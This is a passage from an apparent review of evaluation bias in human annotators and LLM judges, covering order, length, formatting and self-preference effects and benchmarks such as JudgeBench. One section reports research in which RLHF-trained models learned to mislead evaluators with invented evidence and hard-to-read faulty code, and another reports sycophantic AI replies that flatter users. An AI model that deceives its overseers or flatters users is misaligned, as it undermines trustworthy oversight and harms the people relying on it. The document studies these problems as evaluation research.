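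The researchers' sample had only about 60 responses per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three responses and could be chance. They also acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' error rate for authoritative responses was less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, and neither problem is likely to explain a gap that large.

A third group of annotators rated how assertive each response sounded, and their ratings correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show that assertiveness raises scores, because good answers may sound more confident. The style instructions provide better evidence, since responses written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores, and those written under the authoritative one scored slightly higher than those with no style instruction. Complex language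 also correlated with higher quality scores, at 0.53, but it made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

### Persuasive wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) changed the model rather than the style of its responses. It compared people's verdicts on a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that Ouyang and colleagues used.

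The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark. The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task, one learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

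The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The table shows how often they approved an answer that was wrong, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

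| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, wrongful approvals rose by about 59% and 62%, while the models' answers became hardly any more accurate.

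The evaluators put in as much effort with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. It invented more convincing evidence and stuck to one line of argument, while the original sometimes argued for both answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, accuracy improved and approvals of wrong answers rose much less.

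Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge the training half of this study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the reading passages so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model didn't have enough information to find the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but can't learn to answer correctly. Wen's team told them that the limits were part of the design, because a person with little time can't check a long text either. The critics reply that the original paper never mentions these limits and presents its training as standard practice.

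They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, this time using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They didn't retest the other reading reward. For programming, they found milder cuts in roughly a third of the problems but didn't repeat the training.

Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. It has much less bearing on the evaluators, since Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Whatever made the answers persuasive, people who had the passage in front of them and were paid to be right approved about two thirds of the wrong ones.

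### Length, formatting and explanations

Annotators in the study by Hosking and colleagues preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that hold spoken conversations, also reports a preference for longer responses, of 12.9% among human judges and 17.3% among model judges. Its human judges showed almost no order bias. Neither study varied length while keeping the content fixed. A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it contains more, so the length figures are an upper limit on length bias.

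Formatting is easier to isolate, because the same text can appear with or without headings, bold type and bullet points. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared such pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. With only 30 pairs, that is too close to half to show a preference. Four of the five model judges chose the formatted version much more often.

Explanations have a clearer effect, and they matter here because explaining is a large part of what judges mean by depth. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with access to a model's answer, which sometimes came with an explanation. The explanation made them more likely to submit the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. With an explanation, 78.2% of people's answers were correct when the model was right and 17.2% when it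 was wrong, which was lower than when the model gave a wrong answer without an explanation. Explanations also tended to raise people's ratings of the response regardless of its accuracy.

A smaller study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Predicting a model's behaviour is a different task from scoring a response, but both depend on how well a person can spot the flaws in a fluent explanation.

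### Agreement and flattery

People also tend to give higher scores to responses that take their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated the supportive replies higher, even though those replies made them less willing to repair the conflict. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, which covers two of the experiments, reports a difference in rated quality of about 9% in each.

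Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people AI replies to workplace and personal conflicts, written at five levels from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell once the model clearly took the user's side. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared support with disagreement and had no mild option in between. Yu and Rau also didn't ask about overall quality.

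Annotators may not notice when a reply agrees with the user. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice, once with no role instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend endorsed the poster's view of events more often and the therapist less often. The researchers then asked 94 people without clinical training to look for such endorsement in a sample of the replies. By majority vote, these lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. The lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, scoring them 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

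The raters in this study were reading replies to strangers, which may be why they didn't favour the friend. Most hired annotators also read replies to strangers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, so they are closer to the participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and may be easier to flatter.

### Annotators who use AI

Some human annotators may use language models to help them score. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use language models for writing tasks, and a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site, said they used them for open-ended questions. Picking a score from 1 to 5 takes less effort than writing, so the rates for scoring may be lower. Still, Wen and colleagues had to drop programmers whose evaluations looked like ChatGPT's, and they disabled copying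 in their interface to prevent its use.

Many teams now show annotators a model's suggestion and ask them to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this on subjective labelling tasks with 410 annotators. People often accepted the suggestions, so their labels moved towards the model's. They felt more confident but didn't work any faster. Grading a model against these labels, rather than those of unaided people, raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by as much as 0.56 on some labels. Annotators who have seen a model's suggestion therefore can't provide an independent check on that model.

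Assistance can still improve annotation when there are facts to check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected preference data for training reward models, found that people working alone did worse than people guiding models with access to tools, particularly on objective tasks such as mathematics and coding. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model that runs the code gives the annotator new evidence, while a suggested label on a matter of taste mostly gives them another opinion.

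### Time, training and expertise

More time would probably reduce the number of missed errors, but none of these experiments varied time alone. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of responses for errors, a median of over £13 an hour, so the typical annotator spent less than three minutes on both responses, including any time spent looking up facts. The researchers found far more errors in the same kind of material, but they differed from the crowdworkers in motivation and knowledge of the study as well as time. The reading passages used by Wen and colleagues averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Small groups of readers with no time limit had already settled the correct answers, so the questions weren't beyond human ability.

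Training evaluators and paying them for accuracy doesn't seem to be enough under time pressure. Wen's evaluators completed practice rounds, and the researchers removed those who performed badly or simply agreed with the model. The rest still approved more wrong answers after the model's training. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained annotators, or carefully combining scores from several annotators per response, but they tested neither. Averaging alone wouldn't remove a preference for confident wording that the annotators share.

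Expertise helps most when raters are looking for something definite. The two clinically trained raters in the study by Chi and colleagues agreed well on whether a reply was soothing (kappa 0.80), but only moderately on whether it endorsed the poster's view (0.40). The untrained raters' 60% detection rate covers only instances on which both experts agreed, presumably the more obvious ones. As the SummEval ratings showed, experts and crowdworkers may also be scoring different things altogether.

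Professional annotation differs from most of these experiments in ways that could make the biases smaller or larger. A company that employs the same people for months can give them detailed guidelines and correct their recurring mistakes. It may also set quotas that leave them less time per response than Wen's evaluators had. The models have changed too. Hosking and colleagues tested models with 6 to 52 billion parameters in 2023, and Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so annotators may have fewer errors to miss, but the remaining ones are likely to be harder to spot.

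## Experiments on what sways model judges

Model judges are easier to experiment on than people, because researchers can give a model the same comparison thousands of times and change one detail. They usually change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the two responses or the number of words used to make the same point, and count how often the verdict changes. Researchers don't need to know which response is better, because if a judge prefers X in one order and Y in the other, at least one verdict is wrong.

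### The order-swap test

To test for order bias, researchers have the judge compare each pair of responses twice, once in each order. Suppose a judge does this for ten pairs and has to name a winner every time, which makes 20 verdicts:

| Outcome across the two orders | Pairs | Wins for the first place |
|---|---|---|
| Same response wins both times | 6 | 6 of 12 |
| Response in first place wins both times | 3 | 6 of 6 |
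| Response in second place wins both times | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| **Total** | 10 | 12 of 20 |

The winner changed with the order of the responses in four of the ten pairs, so the flip rate is 40%. The response shown first won 12 of the 20 verdicts, or 60%. Without order bias it would win about half, so the judge has a net order bias of 0.10.

A judge can have a high flip rate and no net position bias. For example, if a judge saw ten pairs of responses in both orders, it might choose the response shown first both times for two pairs, the response shown second both times for another two, and the same response in both orders for the other six. Its flip rate would be 40%, but each position would win exactly half the verdicts.

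Repeating the same prompt reveals neither problem. A judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdicts on every repeat, then flip on all ten pairs once the order changed. *Reliability without Validity* reports a milder real case among 17 judges that repeated their MT-Bench verdicts three to five times. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it also had the highest flip rate, 18.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as repeatable (0.988) and flipped on 12.2% of pairs.

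Minimax M2.7 had a net order bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs when the two responses were swapped. It was also the least repeatable of the 17 judges, at 0.888, so some of those changes were probably random and would have happened without the swap.

### How large order bias is

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected more than 150,000 evaluations from 15 model judges, using responses that about 40 models had written for 22 tasks. Chance could not explain the order bias, which varied a lot between judges and tasks. The bias depended little on the length of the material in the prompt but strongly on the gap in quality between the responses, and it was worst when the two were close in quality.

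A formula from Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, shows why. It uses the same curve as the reward model described earlier. Leaving out length for now, it is

P(judge picks the first response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*q*₁ − *q*₂ + *k*)))

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the quality of the first and second responses, and *k* is a fixed bonus for being first. Suppose *k* is 0.5. If the responses are equally good, each wins 62% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, a difference of 24 percentage points. If one is better by 3, it wins 97% of the time when it comes first and 92% when it comes second, a difference of 5 points. Order bias therefore distorts comparisons between two strong models the most.

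*Reliability without Validity* reports that the net order bias of 21 judges in 2026 ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench. Models from the same family can differ widely, as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, compared with 0.045 for the older GPT-4o.

These figures don't fit the reported flip rates very well. When a judge has to name a winner, net bias can't exceed half the flip rate (in the ten-pair example, net bias is 0.10 and the flip rate is 40%). Qwen 3 8B's net bias of 0.192 would require a flip rate of at least 38%, twice the reported figure. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed this limit. The most likely reason is that the judges could also call ties. A judge that called a tie in 10% of comparisons and split the rest evenly would pick the first response in 45% of all comparisons,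 which the paper's formula would count as a bias of 0.05. The flip rates are safer to rely on, and Qwen 3 8B is among the worst judges by that measure too.

Harder comparisons usually produced more flips. The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, on only about 2% of pairs, perhaps because they usually identified the correct answer.

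Other recent experiments found much higher rates. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the responses in 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Llama's rate is higher than random guessing would produce, even with ties as a third possible verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could be chance.

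*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a judge favours the first or second response can depend on the layout of the prompt. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, reversing the order changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs. The researchers also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. With the article last, it chose the first on 7% and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

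Soumik's 2026 paper on formatting, discussed earlier, is also called *Judging the Judges*, and it concludes that order bias is now negligible. Its five judges had a net bias of at most 0.04. But Soumik measured this on pairs of identical responses and let the judges call a tie. Recognizing identical texts is much easier than choosing between different texts of similar quality, so the low figures are weak evidence about order bias in close comparisons.

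### What reduces order bias

The standard remedy, used by Zheng and colleagues, is to record a tie when the verdicts in the two orders conflict. In the ten-pair example, this gives neither position an advantage, but it leaves four pairs tied and requires judging every pair twice. The winners of the other six pairs may still be wrong, because a judge that prefers long responses will pick the longer one in either order.

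Zarei and colleagues found that letting the judge call a tie, with no other change, made it less consistent in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. They counted a judge as inconsistent on a pair if it named different winners in the two orders, or named a winner in one and called a tie in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, the inconsistency rate rose from 27% to 39%. Outright reversals fell to 13% of pairs, but on another 26% the judge called a tie in only one order.

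The researchers also had the judges compare the summaries separately on informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency. In one version, the judges first had to write an analysis of each summary. Requiring this analysis and allowing ties cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%, compared with using the criteria alone.

Using judgment by criteria as the baseline overstates the improvement, because splitting the verdict into criteria had itself made most judges less consistent. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency was 46% when it simply named the better summary, 82% when it judged by criteria, and 36% when the analysis and tie option were added. Compared with naming the better summary, the full procedure reduced inconsistency in seven of the eight combinations and increased it in one.

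Much of the new consistency came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner both times on only 9% to 29%. Many of these ties may be correct, since the summaries were very similar, but no human judges checked them.

Inconsistency remained highest on informativeness, with a median of 43%, compared with 4% on fluency. Informativeness, which is close to what other scoring prompts call depth, is hard to judge even with clear criteria because the judge has to work out which important facts each summary includes.

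### Length bias

Early experiments found that length easily swayed model judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with repetitive lists and found that this could mislead every judge they tested, though GPT-4 was much less susceptible than the others. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in 2026. For each of its 21 judges, the researchers correlated the difference in length between two responses with the judge's verdict. No correlation exceeded 0.011, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They note that earlier studies attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to such effects, and recommend no longer treating length bias as a leading concern under standard pairwise prompts.

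The correlations can't support that conclusion. People also tend to prefer longer answers, so even a judge that matched their preferences perfectly would have a positive correlation with length. Each judge's correlation should be compared with the human experts' correlation on the same pairs. A judge with a much lower correlation than the experts may be penalising useful detail. The researchers also warn against generalising from their single prompt to other prompts and tasks.

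Soumik tested length more directly, with 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called these pairs ties. The same five judges also appear in *Reliability without Validity*. In the table, net preference is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer version minus the share on which it chose the shorter one:

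| Judge | Net preference for the expanded version | Correlation of verdicts with length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Three judges clearly preferred the expanded versions, yet their correlations are the lowest of the five. Some expansions may have added something useful, and 50 pairs is a small sample. But the correlations don't seem to measure the same thing as the experiment.

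The near-zero correlations may come from how the analysis combined the two orders. If it swapped the responses but kept the original length difference, it would count each consistent preference once for the longer response and once against it, so the correlation would be close to zero for any consistent judge. This is only a guess, but it would explain why 21 very different judges all had correlations so close to zero.

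Length also had a large effect on the *Guardian* summaries. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then set a target of 10% of the article's length for each summary. A program counted the words and sent the summary back for revision until it was within the permitted range. The average gap fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. The judges may not have been rewarding length itself, since the original longer summaries may have contained more facts, but the drop shows how much a ranking can depend on allowing models different lengths.

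### Padding and apparent substance

Some kinds of extra text help a response and others hurt it. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements, so they knew the quality of each. They then elaborated some answers with clauses that sounded authoritative but contained no information. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated one every time, but obvious filler lowered an answer's chances. These opposite effects can cancel out in an analysis that only counts words.

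The researchers ran 15 judges on sets of 30 such answers, each including five that were entirely correct, and counted how many of those five were in each judge's top five. Llama 3.1 8B's top five included half of them, and GPT-4o-mini's included 56%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 put all five at the top, although Opus judged only one set. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred the plain answers. These results fit the idea that length bias has faded in the strongest models, but cheaper models do much of the large-scale judging.

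Judging both orders made no difference here. The five most affected judges that could still tell good answers from bad found an average of 61% of the correct answers with or without swapping. The elaborated answer had the same advantage in either position.

The effect of length is hard to subtract afterwards. Xu and colleagues add a bonus *c* to their formula for the longer response. Suppose a judge picks a long response over a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 in the formula. The long response may be better by 1 and the judge neutral about length (*c* = 0), or the responses may be equally good and the judge biased toward length (*c* = 1). Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help the researchers tell which was right.

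A statistical correction for length depends on an assumption about how length relates to quality, usually that the two are unrelated. Xu and colleagues had made this true of their own answers, and the correction raised the share of correct answers that the five affected judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On SummEval, the set of news summaries that Narayanan used, human raters tended to score longer summaries higher, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

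Writing the same content at two lengths separates the effect of presentation from that of content, because any preference between the versions must then come from their presentation. Researchers can do this in an experiment, but usually not with responses that other models have already written. A few trusted human labels can at least show whether a length correction helps on a particular task. Leaderboards have also adopted length corrections, with similar assumptions.

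Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate length from quality. Their nine model judges gave longer responses higher scores, but the relationship effectively disappeared once the researchers controlled for human ratings of the same responses. The judges apparently favored length about as much as the human raters did. This method cannot show whether the raters were themselves too generous to long responses.

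### Self-preference

Language models often score their own responses highly. This may be bias, but a strong model's responses may also be better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right because they had too little data and the differences were small.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how raw figures can misleadingly suggest that a model judge favours itself. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own responses to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. But a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's responses 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen had slightly underrated itself.

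Chen and colleagues treat the panel's verdicts as "gold judgments", a substitute for the truth. They define self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own responses minus the win rate the panel gives those responses. On a sample of 100 pairs, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Larger models favoured themselves less. In comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, self-preference was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion version.

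Much of the small model's excess self-preference may come from bad judging. If its responses deserve to win 8% of the time but it picks winners at random, it will choose its own 50% of the time and appear to have a self-preference of 42 percentage points. The method removes the advantage of a strong model's better responses, but a weak model's inability to judge can still be measured as favouritism.

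Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human ratings as the standard of quality. Nine models each answered 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored every response on six qualities, including helpfulness and completeness, and the same nine models scored the responses as judges. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *s* + *f*

The terms *a* and *b* account for a judge being harsher or more lenient than people. The bonus *s* applies only to the judge's own responses, and *f* only to those of other models in its family. In the paper's illustration, *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.25. If people score two responses at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's response and 0.65 to its own.

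As judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses a bonus, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored only about 0.02 apart on a scale with a maximum of 1. That gap is roughly the size of the bonus, so self-preference could change which of the two ranked higher.

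This result depends on how well the human ratings capture quality. If the annotators missed some of a strong model's advantages, the regression would attribute part of its deserved lead to bias. The researchers partly addressed this by replacing the human ratings with scores from models outside the family under test, and they found a similar pattern.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares only responses of about equal quality. Two outside models scored the responses of 20 models to 100 requests out of 10, and the researchers paired responses whose scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They counted how often each judge picked its own response in both orders of presentation. They then subtracted a baseline rate, which was how often the judge picked a designated response in both orders when neither response was its own.

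Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a self-preference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference, at −0.229. Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. A model's ability to recognise a much better response was only weakly related to its fairness to others. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that larger models tended to be fairer, though their most biased models were far smaller than most of these 20.

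Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't also remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The designated response in the baseline is arbitrary, so it should win about half of the comparisons in which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them will still pick its own answers more often than the baseline rate. The baseline mainly corrects for how often a judge gives consistent verdicts.

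Style seems to explain a good part of self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both responses in the same lively style, the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. A judge may therefore favour its own responses just because it prefers their style, without recognising them as its own, though the effect on a ranking is the same either way.

### What reduces self-preference

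Explicit criteria reduce self-preference somewhat. Yang and colleagues had four model judges that strongly favoured their own responses choose the better response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The response that won on most criteria was the overall winner. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but by 69.9% for LongCat and by less than 20% on average for the other three. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes made it slightly worse.

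Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend using a panel of judges from different model families when no human ratings are available. If one of three judges gives its own responses a bonus of 0.06, averaging the scores reduces the bonus to 0.02. Excluding judges from scoring their own family's responses would remove it. Neither step corrects preferences that all the judges share, like those in the study of Indian languages by Mukherjee and colleagues.

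### Formatting, authority and hidden influences

Formatting had the largest effect of any feature Soumik tested. The net preference for formatted text over the same content in plain prose was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o was close to neutral at +0.10. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers, so a judge can be swayed by formatting even if it doesn't favor longer answers. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct for formatting either, but converting them all to plain text before judging would remove most of the difference.

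Judges may also favour a response because it appeals to an authority, such as an expert or a cited source. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found this bias in both people and models. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the elaborations had a similar effect because they sounded knowledgeable, even though they named no authority.

A judge's written explanation may not mention what swayed its verdict, as GPT-4's verdicts on Japanese etiquette showed. Some influences would be hard to guess from any explanation. Zarei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option to call two summaries equal, yet when the article came first, offering that option raised the first summary's share of wins from 76% to 85%.

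Since each remedy deals with only some of these biases, Soumik combined several. Judges reasoned step by step and scored five criteria, seeing each pair of responses in both orders, and conflicting verdicts were recorded as a tie. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, to 71.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by less, and their gains could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may come from the extra ties, because a tie counted as correct whenever the human had also called one.

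## Tests in which the right answer is known

Swapping the order of two responses can show that a judge contradicts itself, but not how often it is right. To measure accuracy, researchers need pairs in which one response is correct and the other is wrong, regardless of which one people prefer. For example, one response might say that the daytime moon reflects sunlight, and the other that it glows because it is hot. The researchers show the judge many such pairs and count how often it picks the correct response.

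Some of those picks will be lucky. Suppose a judge can tell the responses apart in a share *s* of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. Its accuracy will be

*s* + (1 − *s*) / 2

A judge that scores 80% may therefore be able to distinguish only 60% of the pairs. If the correct response is equally likely to come first or second, *s* equals Cohen's kappa.

### Responses that look good but miss the instruction

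Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a test made of 419 pairs of responses in which only one response follows the instruction. They took 100 pairs from existing preference datasets, editing or discarding any in which neither response was objectively better. They designed the other 319 to mislead a judge.

For the largest group of misleading pairs, the researchers took an instruction and found a similar but different one in the same dataset. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. The second answer usually reads better, but it answers the wrong request. The researchers ran four judges based on ChatGPT on each pair in both orders, and dropped the pairs for which most of the eight verdicts were correct.

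GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the misleading ones. Judges based on ChatGPT and Llama 2 did little better than guessing on the misleading pairs, although the selection method made these pairs especially difficult for ChatGPT. Two reward models, one of them trained on human preferences, scored 31% and 38%, far enough below half to show that they systematically preferred the polished response.

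The prompt considerably affected GPT-4's accuracy. Rules such as prioritising honest execution of the instruction raised its accuracy on the misleading pairs to 80.8%. When GPT-4 also had to reason before deciding, its accuracy fell to 76.6%, because its reasoning often favoured the response that looked better on the surface. The best prompt combined the rules with criteria and a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote for itself, and raised accuracy to 82.8%. Having GPT-4 reconcile its verdicts from both orders of the responses raised its consistency from 91% to 97% but left its accuracy at about 80%.

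Zeng and colleagues compare the 82.8% with the 95% rate at which two experts agreed with each other on a sample of 60 misleading pairs. The gap in accuracy is probably larger than that comparison suggests, because two experts who were each right 97% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would agree only 94% of the time.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reran LLMBar with eight newer judges. Reversing the order of the two responses changed the verdict on 32% of pairs for the small Qwen3-1.7B and on 12% to 15% for models from MiniMax. Judges that changed their verdicts more often tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.957 across the eight. Part of that correlation may be arithmetic, since at least one verdict must be wrong whenever the two differ.

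### Hard questions with subtle mistakes

A careful reader can see which LLMBar response misses the instruction. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) designed *JudgeBench* so that finding the mistake would take knowledge or reasoning. They started with difficult exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and coding problems, all with answer keys or automatic tests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct response to each with an incorrect one.

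GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The researchers also removed responses that had failed the automatic check only because of their format. The final set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

Judges saw each pair in both orders. They got credit for naming the correct response twice, or once with a tie in the other order, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. The table shows the accuracy of four models with the same prompt:

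| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 80.9% |

With a simpler prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%. A judge that guessed each verdict at random would name the correct response in both orders only 25% of the time, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's score as no better than random guessing. GPT-4o detected some of the mistakes, but it still failed on about half the pairs.

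The two strongest judges in the table, both from OpenAI, work through a problem at length before answering. They did much better than GPT-4o on reasoning and coding, but their lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on knowledge was small. A model can solve a logic puzzle by thinking longer, but extra thinking probably can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### Scores in 2026

By spring 2026, the best judges got nearly all of these pairs right. *Reliability without Validity* reports the following accuracy for five of its 21 judges:

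| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% |

GPT-4o's score rose from 56.6% in the original study to 66.7% in the 2026 study, but the later study used a different prompt and counted one verdict per pair, which is more forgiving. The rise therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o improved. If it could distinguish a third of the pairs and guessed on the rest, it would score 67% with one verdict per pair and 50% under the original rule, close to the two reported scores. The original and 2026 scores shouldn't be compared directly, but the differences within the 2026 table are real and large.

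The top two scores may be slightly too high. Gemini's kappa of 0.841 corresponds to an accuracy of about 92%, and Claude's 0.875 to about 94%. The reported accuracies may leave out pairs for which the judge named no winner. GPT-5.4's 81.2% is probably too low, because it judged without its built-in reasoning. All 21 judges came out by March 2026, and newer models would probably score higher.

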